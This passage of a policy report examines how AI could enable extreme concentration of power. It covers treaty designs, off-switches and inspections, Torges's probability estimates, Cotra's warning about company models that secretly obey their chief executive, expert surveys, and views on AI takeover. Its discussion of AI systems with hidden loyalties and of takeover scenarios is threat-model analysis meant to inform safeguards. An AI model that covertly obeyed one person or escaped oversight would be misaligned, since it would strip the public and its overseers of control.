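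Bengio now puts more emphasis on regulation. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that the world faced three threats from AI: misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. According to the text of his speech (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*), developers should have to hold a licence, carry liability insurance and report every security incident. They would also have to convince independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before releasing it. International agreements would guarantee these standards, and no company or country could build a system capable of large-scale harm.

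Most of these measures would work better against accidents and misuse than against coups. Insurance would be worthless after a successful coup, because the winners would control the courts. A president could use licences to reward obedient companies and close down the others. The requirement for independent experts would be more promising, especially if the experts had to come from several countries and search each model for secret loyalties before anyone could use it.

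LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to build trustworthy AI, continues part of the earlier idea. It has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Because two governments fund it, it is less likely to become a national project. However, that sum is a small fraction of what the leading companies spend, so LawZero is more likely to supply tools for checking frontier models than to build a rival model.

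Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a global assembly of ordinary citizens, rather than governments or experts, help decide how fast AI should advance. The assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments. If organisers chose its members by lottery, as they usually do for citizens' assemblies, rulers could not pack the assembly in advance. Rulers could still threaten members' families or refuse to let members travel. The assembly would also need governments to carry out its decisions, so it could more easily expose a bargain between rulers than stop one.

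### If a leading member cancelled elections in year three

Suppose the United States, China and 18 other countries have signed an AI treaty. In its third year, the American president cancels the next elections and puts the country's AI companies under the president's office. Inspectors still have access, and no company has exceeded the training limits. The table compares what the other members could do under each design.

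| Design | What others could detect | What they could withhold | What they could stop | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup safeguards (Davidson and colleagues) | Suspicious orders, if alerts and records reach independent people | Models from companies that refuse to cooperate | Some unlawful uses of AI | The president replaces the auditors and suppliers |
| Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | Unreported training | New chips | Growth in American compute | Installed chips keep working |
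| Allied project (Belfield) | Changes at sites with allied staff | Staff, money and chips | Joint training runs | The host country seizes the sites |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Signs of a bid for world dominance | Little | An unfinished project | Repression at home provokes no response |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | Dangerous uses as well as training | Models and compute, in stages | Whole data centres | The president disables the switches, or members misuse them |
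| Licences and outside experts (Bengio) | Unsafe models and reported incidents | Approval | Unlicensed training | The president controls the licensing office |

None of these designs makes cancelling an election a breach in itself. China would be unlikely to sign one that did, since its citizens do not choose their national leaders in competitive elections, and few American senators would let foreign officials rule on an American vote. A treaty could instead let members respond to changes in who controls AI. Each country would declare who could give orders to its largest systems, who audited them, and their models' fingerprints. If a president dismissed the auditors or replaced a model with one that no longer refused unlawful orders, the other members could demand an immediate inspection.

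China could accept such a clause without promising to become a democracy, because the clause would compare each government only with its own earlier declaration. It would not help people already living under a dictatorship. It would also not cover a president who cancelled an election without changing the AI systems, though that president would still depend on human soldiers and officials.

The speed of the response could matter as much as its strength. Suppose the president needs 12 months to replace enough of the security forces with AI. If inspectors take three months to confirm what is happening, the members argue for another three, and a ban on new chips takes a year to have much effect, the response will come six months too late. Off-switches and chip licences that lapse unless other governments renew them would both work within days, provided the president had not already found a way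 around them.

The other members would also have to be willing to act. China's leaders might prefer a weakened or friendly American president to a dispute over who controlled American AI. Allies that relied on American troops would hesitate to switch off American data centres, and a nuclear-armed president could treat the attempt as an attack. An arrangement that six of 20 members can activate is more likely to work despite this reluctance than one that needs China's consent, but all six would still be taking a serious risk.

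Foreign governments probably could not remove the president, but they might keep the president dependent on people who could refuse orders. Cutting off the models that ran the police and the army would do this better than shutting down every data centre. A full shutdown would close hospitals and banks, which would hurt the president's opponents too and could persuade many Americans that the foreign governments were the real enemy.

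## How likely researchers think extreme concentration of power is

Few governments would accept shared off-switches or intrusive inspections to prevent an outcome they thought was extremely unlikely. Researchers rely on judgement to estimate how likely extreme concentration of power is, because nobody has ever controlled the whole world and there is no historical record to use. The most detailed recent estimate comes from one person, while larger surveys asked vaguer questions.

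### How Torges arrives at 23%

Torges gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment in time. The estimate includes cases where a group sets the goals of the AI systems running the world and then steps back.

The overall chance of such a takeover depends heavily on those two assumptions. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and developers have a 60% chance of aligning it (both numbers are invented), the overall chance is about 11%. Someone who expected alignment to fail would put it lower still, even if they agreed with Torges about politics.

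Torges gives each route to power a probability range and adds up the midpoints. The range for an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI is 2–10%, which contributes 6 percentage points. Routes involving only the leaders of AI companies contribute about 8 points, and the remaining routes, all of which involve a head of government, contribute roughly 9. One of these is the bargain between leaders of the strongest states. Another, an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company, is one of the two most likely routes on the list.

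Adding the routes together is reasonable, since only one group can end up in control. Using the middle of each range is more questionable. If the chance of an autocracy overtaking the democracies is more likely to be near 2% than near 10%, 6% is too high. Torges accepts that the 23% total could be a few points lower, or about 25% with less likely routes included. The list leaves out terrorists, individual military officers and international organisations, which Torges considers less likely to take over. The total therefore doesn't cover someone capturing a world AI authority, which is what some critics of a global agreement fear most.

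Every route except the leaders' bargain also depends on some country gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which Torges gives a 70% chance. If the true figure were 35%, those routes would be about half as likely. The bargain can account for at most half of the remaining 9 points, because it is less likely than the alliance between an elected leader and a company.

| Route | Contribution with the 70% figure | Contribution with 35% |
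|---|---|---|
| Autocracy overtakes the democracies | 6 points | 3 points |
| Company leaders only | About 8 points | About 4 points |
| Other routes involving a head of government | About 9 points | About 4.5 to 7 points |
| Total | About 23% | About 11.5% to 14% |

This is only a rough guide. The bargain might be more likely if no country could dominate alone, because rulers would have more to gain from sharing power.

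All the inputs are personal judgements. Torges built a simple quantitative model to help set the ranges, but its inputs were more detailed guesses. Such a model can test whether guesses are consistent with each other, but not whether they are right.

Autocracies are behind in most aspects of AI, and would have to catch up by stealing models, sabotaging competitors, finding a different technical approach or putting AI to use faster. Torges expects them to do better if superintelligence takes a long time to arrive, because industrial capacity might then matter more and their governments can direct more investment with fewer rules. A treaty that halted frontier training for 20 years would therefore give an autocracy 20 years to build factories and power stations, unless the treaty also limited their construction.

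### Whether a company could overpower a state

In June 2026 Cotra argued that a lead of a few months, which means little today, could make one company more powerful than its own government if AI greatly accelerated AI research. For example, if research sped up tenfold, a company three months ahead would have a lead worth 30 months of progress at the old pace.

Police and armies will increasingly need AI to defend against other people's AI, so they might have to depend entirely on the leading company's systems. If those systems secretly obeyed the chief executive, Cotra writes, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole US government. The company could also keep its best systems for itself and use them to design weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra considers this plausible if AI improves fast enough, but gives no probability.

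Torges's 8% estimate would be higher if governments could not intervene. American officials have shown they can delay a company's models, but they did so when its rivals had similar ones. How much the two arguments conflict depends mostly on how quickly a company pulls ahead. A government might intervene in time if that took two years, but not if it took two months and the company kept its progress secret.

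A commenter on Cotra's essay thinks governments are much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and let the executive branch decide whom the models obey. That would protect the state from the company, but it would give the head of government the tools for a coup. This scenario resembles the route Torges describes, in which an elected leader and an AI company join forces.

Cotra doubts that keeping several companies equally advanced is the answer, because it is hard to arrange and a closer race leaves less time for safety work. One alternative is to make companies sell any model they use internally. Legislators, auditors and competitors could then have AI as good as the leader's, but so could criminals and foreign dictators if companies had to sell to every buyer. Cotra would also require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and would have outsiders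 check compliance with both rules.

### What surveys of AI researchers asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the largest survey with a question about authoritarian use of AI, conducted in autumn 2023. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, about 15% of those invited. Of the 1,345 who rated a list of scenarios, 73% thought that "authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations" deserved substantial or extreme concern.

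The answers measure how concerned researchers are, but not how likely they think extreme concentration of power is. One researcher might choose "extreme" because such control already exists in Xinjiang, and another because a permanent world dictatorship would be terrible even if it were very unlikely.

The same survey shows how easily researchers' forecasts change. In 2022, they collectively expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, they put the date at 2047, but gave 2116 when asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of non-technical matters, a warning that applies even more to predictions about coups and dictators than to predictions about software.

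Some respondents also gave a probability for AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across the 1,321 answers. It is unclear whether a dictatorship run by 20 humans would count, since those 20 people would still hold power. Audience members at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question before the event, with a mean of 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most people.

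A newer study comes closer to measuring the probability of concentrated power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks and placed power centralisation among the five most severe. On average, they gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk.

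This is a much lower bar than Torges's. The study counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" as a catastrophe. An expert who imagined a monopoly costing consumers more than $100 billion could therefore have given power centralisation a high score. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm, and that lock-in might belong in the same category as 100 million deaths rather than one million.

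Another reason to treat the number cautiously is that the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with those practical steps. If the risks were independent, this would imply at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but people asked about 24 dangers one at a time may still give too much probability to each. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages.

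Professional forecasters have tended to be less alarmed about AI in general. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That question covered only extinction, so the estimate excludes the chance of a permanent dictatorship that everyone survives.

### What foreign policy experts expect

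The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed people who know more about governments than most AI researchers do. It collected 362 responses between April and June 2026, about a third of them incomplete. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and a network of similar institutes. They give no response rate and say the sample is not statistically representative. Among respondents who gave their background, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older and 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science.

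These experts split almost evenly on whether only two or three actors (46%) or dozens (54%) will be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and few chose an answer near the middle. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected only two or three, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. These forecasts are about who can build frontier AI, not who will hold political power, since even two or three developers could all be answerable to courts and voters.

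More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, and they thought a bilateral deal between the United States and China was the most likely source of any binding agreement. Forty-three percent said such an agreement would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents were thinking of nuclear treaties, which limit how many states have nuclear weapons. A substantial minority of these foreign policy experts therefore share one premise of the argument that a treaty could entrench its founders.

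*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that three quarters of respondents expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035, and almost 70% thought AI companies would gain the most. These results give Cotra's concern some support, but a company can gain a great deal of leverage over a government without being able to overpower it.

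The summary also lists democratic backsliding among the experts' top concerns, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The question, from CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, was where institutions that failed to keep up with AI were most likely to cause instability. It had only four specific answer options, and the summary lists three of them as top concerns.

### What leading researchers fear most

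The best-known warnings from AI scientists are mainly about losing control of AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) gives MIRI's view that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, as saying that 10% would be a reasonable figure to give governments for the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 Hinton put the "existential threat" at more than 50%. Both figures are for the threat from AI itself, and neither is recent.

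Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed surveillance and other misuse in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, but most of the book is about keeping control of machines more capable than people. Bengio now gives the concentration of power as much prominence as misuse and loss of control, and Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat of AI-enabled tyranny. Davidson and colleagues consider AI-enabled coups about as important as an AI takeover, and much more neglected.

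The emphasis differs partly because Bensinger and colleagues expect alignment to fail, while Torges assumes it succeeds. Both views could therefore be correct.

### Disagreements about facts

Researchers disagree about questions of fact, such as whether developers will solve alignment and whether one country can pull decisively ahead. They also disagree about whether power could become extremely concentrated without a few people seizing it. In an interview presented by Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought expects that an elite with much better AI could make elections irrelevant without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls the risk of humans losing influence "substantial" even if nobody seeks power. Torges deliberately excludes cases where nobody seizes power, so a person worried about those would have to add their probability to the 23%.

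The forum post *Extreme power concentration* argues that automation can shift power to those who control AI even when no country has a decisive lead, though its author is uncertain how large the problem is. If the argument is right, halving Torges's 70% figure would lower the estimated risk of a world dictator but not of national ones. A world with 30 permanent dictatorships, none able to conquer the others, would not count toward Torges's total, but other governments would still have to negotiate with regimes whose people could never replace them.

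### Disagreements about how bad it would be

Researchers who agreed on every probability might still disagree about what to prevent first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove in the same category as human extinction, because humanity would never recover its full potential. It classes AI-enabled control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophe from which recovery is possible. The disagreement over priorities is therefore partly a factual one about how long such a regime would last.

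Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI doing so. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about the careers charity 80,000 Hours' study of the problem, mentions people who see little difference because most of the future's value would be lost either way. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* finds both benefits and costs in having many value systems guide the future. How bad a small ruling group would be also depends on who was in it, which nobody can know in advance.

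Whether a treaty is worth signing can depend on these judgements. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without a treaty there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance of a permanent human dictatorship. A treaty would cut the chance of a takeover to 2% but raise the chance of a dictatorship to 30%. If both outcomes are equally bad, the total risk rises from 30% to 32%, and the treaty does slightly more harm than good. If a dictatorship is only half as bad, its probability counts half as much, and the weighted risk falls from 20% to 17%. Signing is the better choice only if a dictatorship is less than 80% as bad as a takeover.
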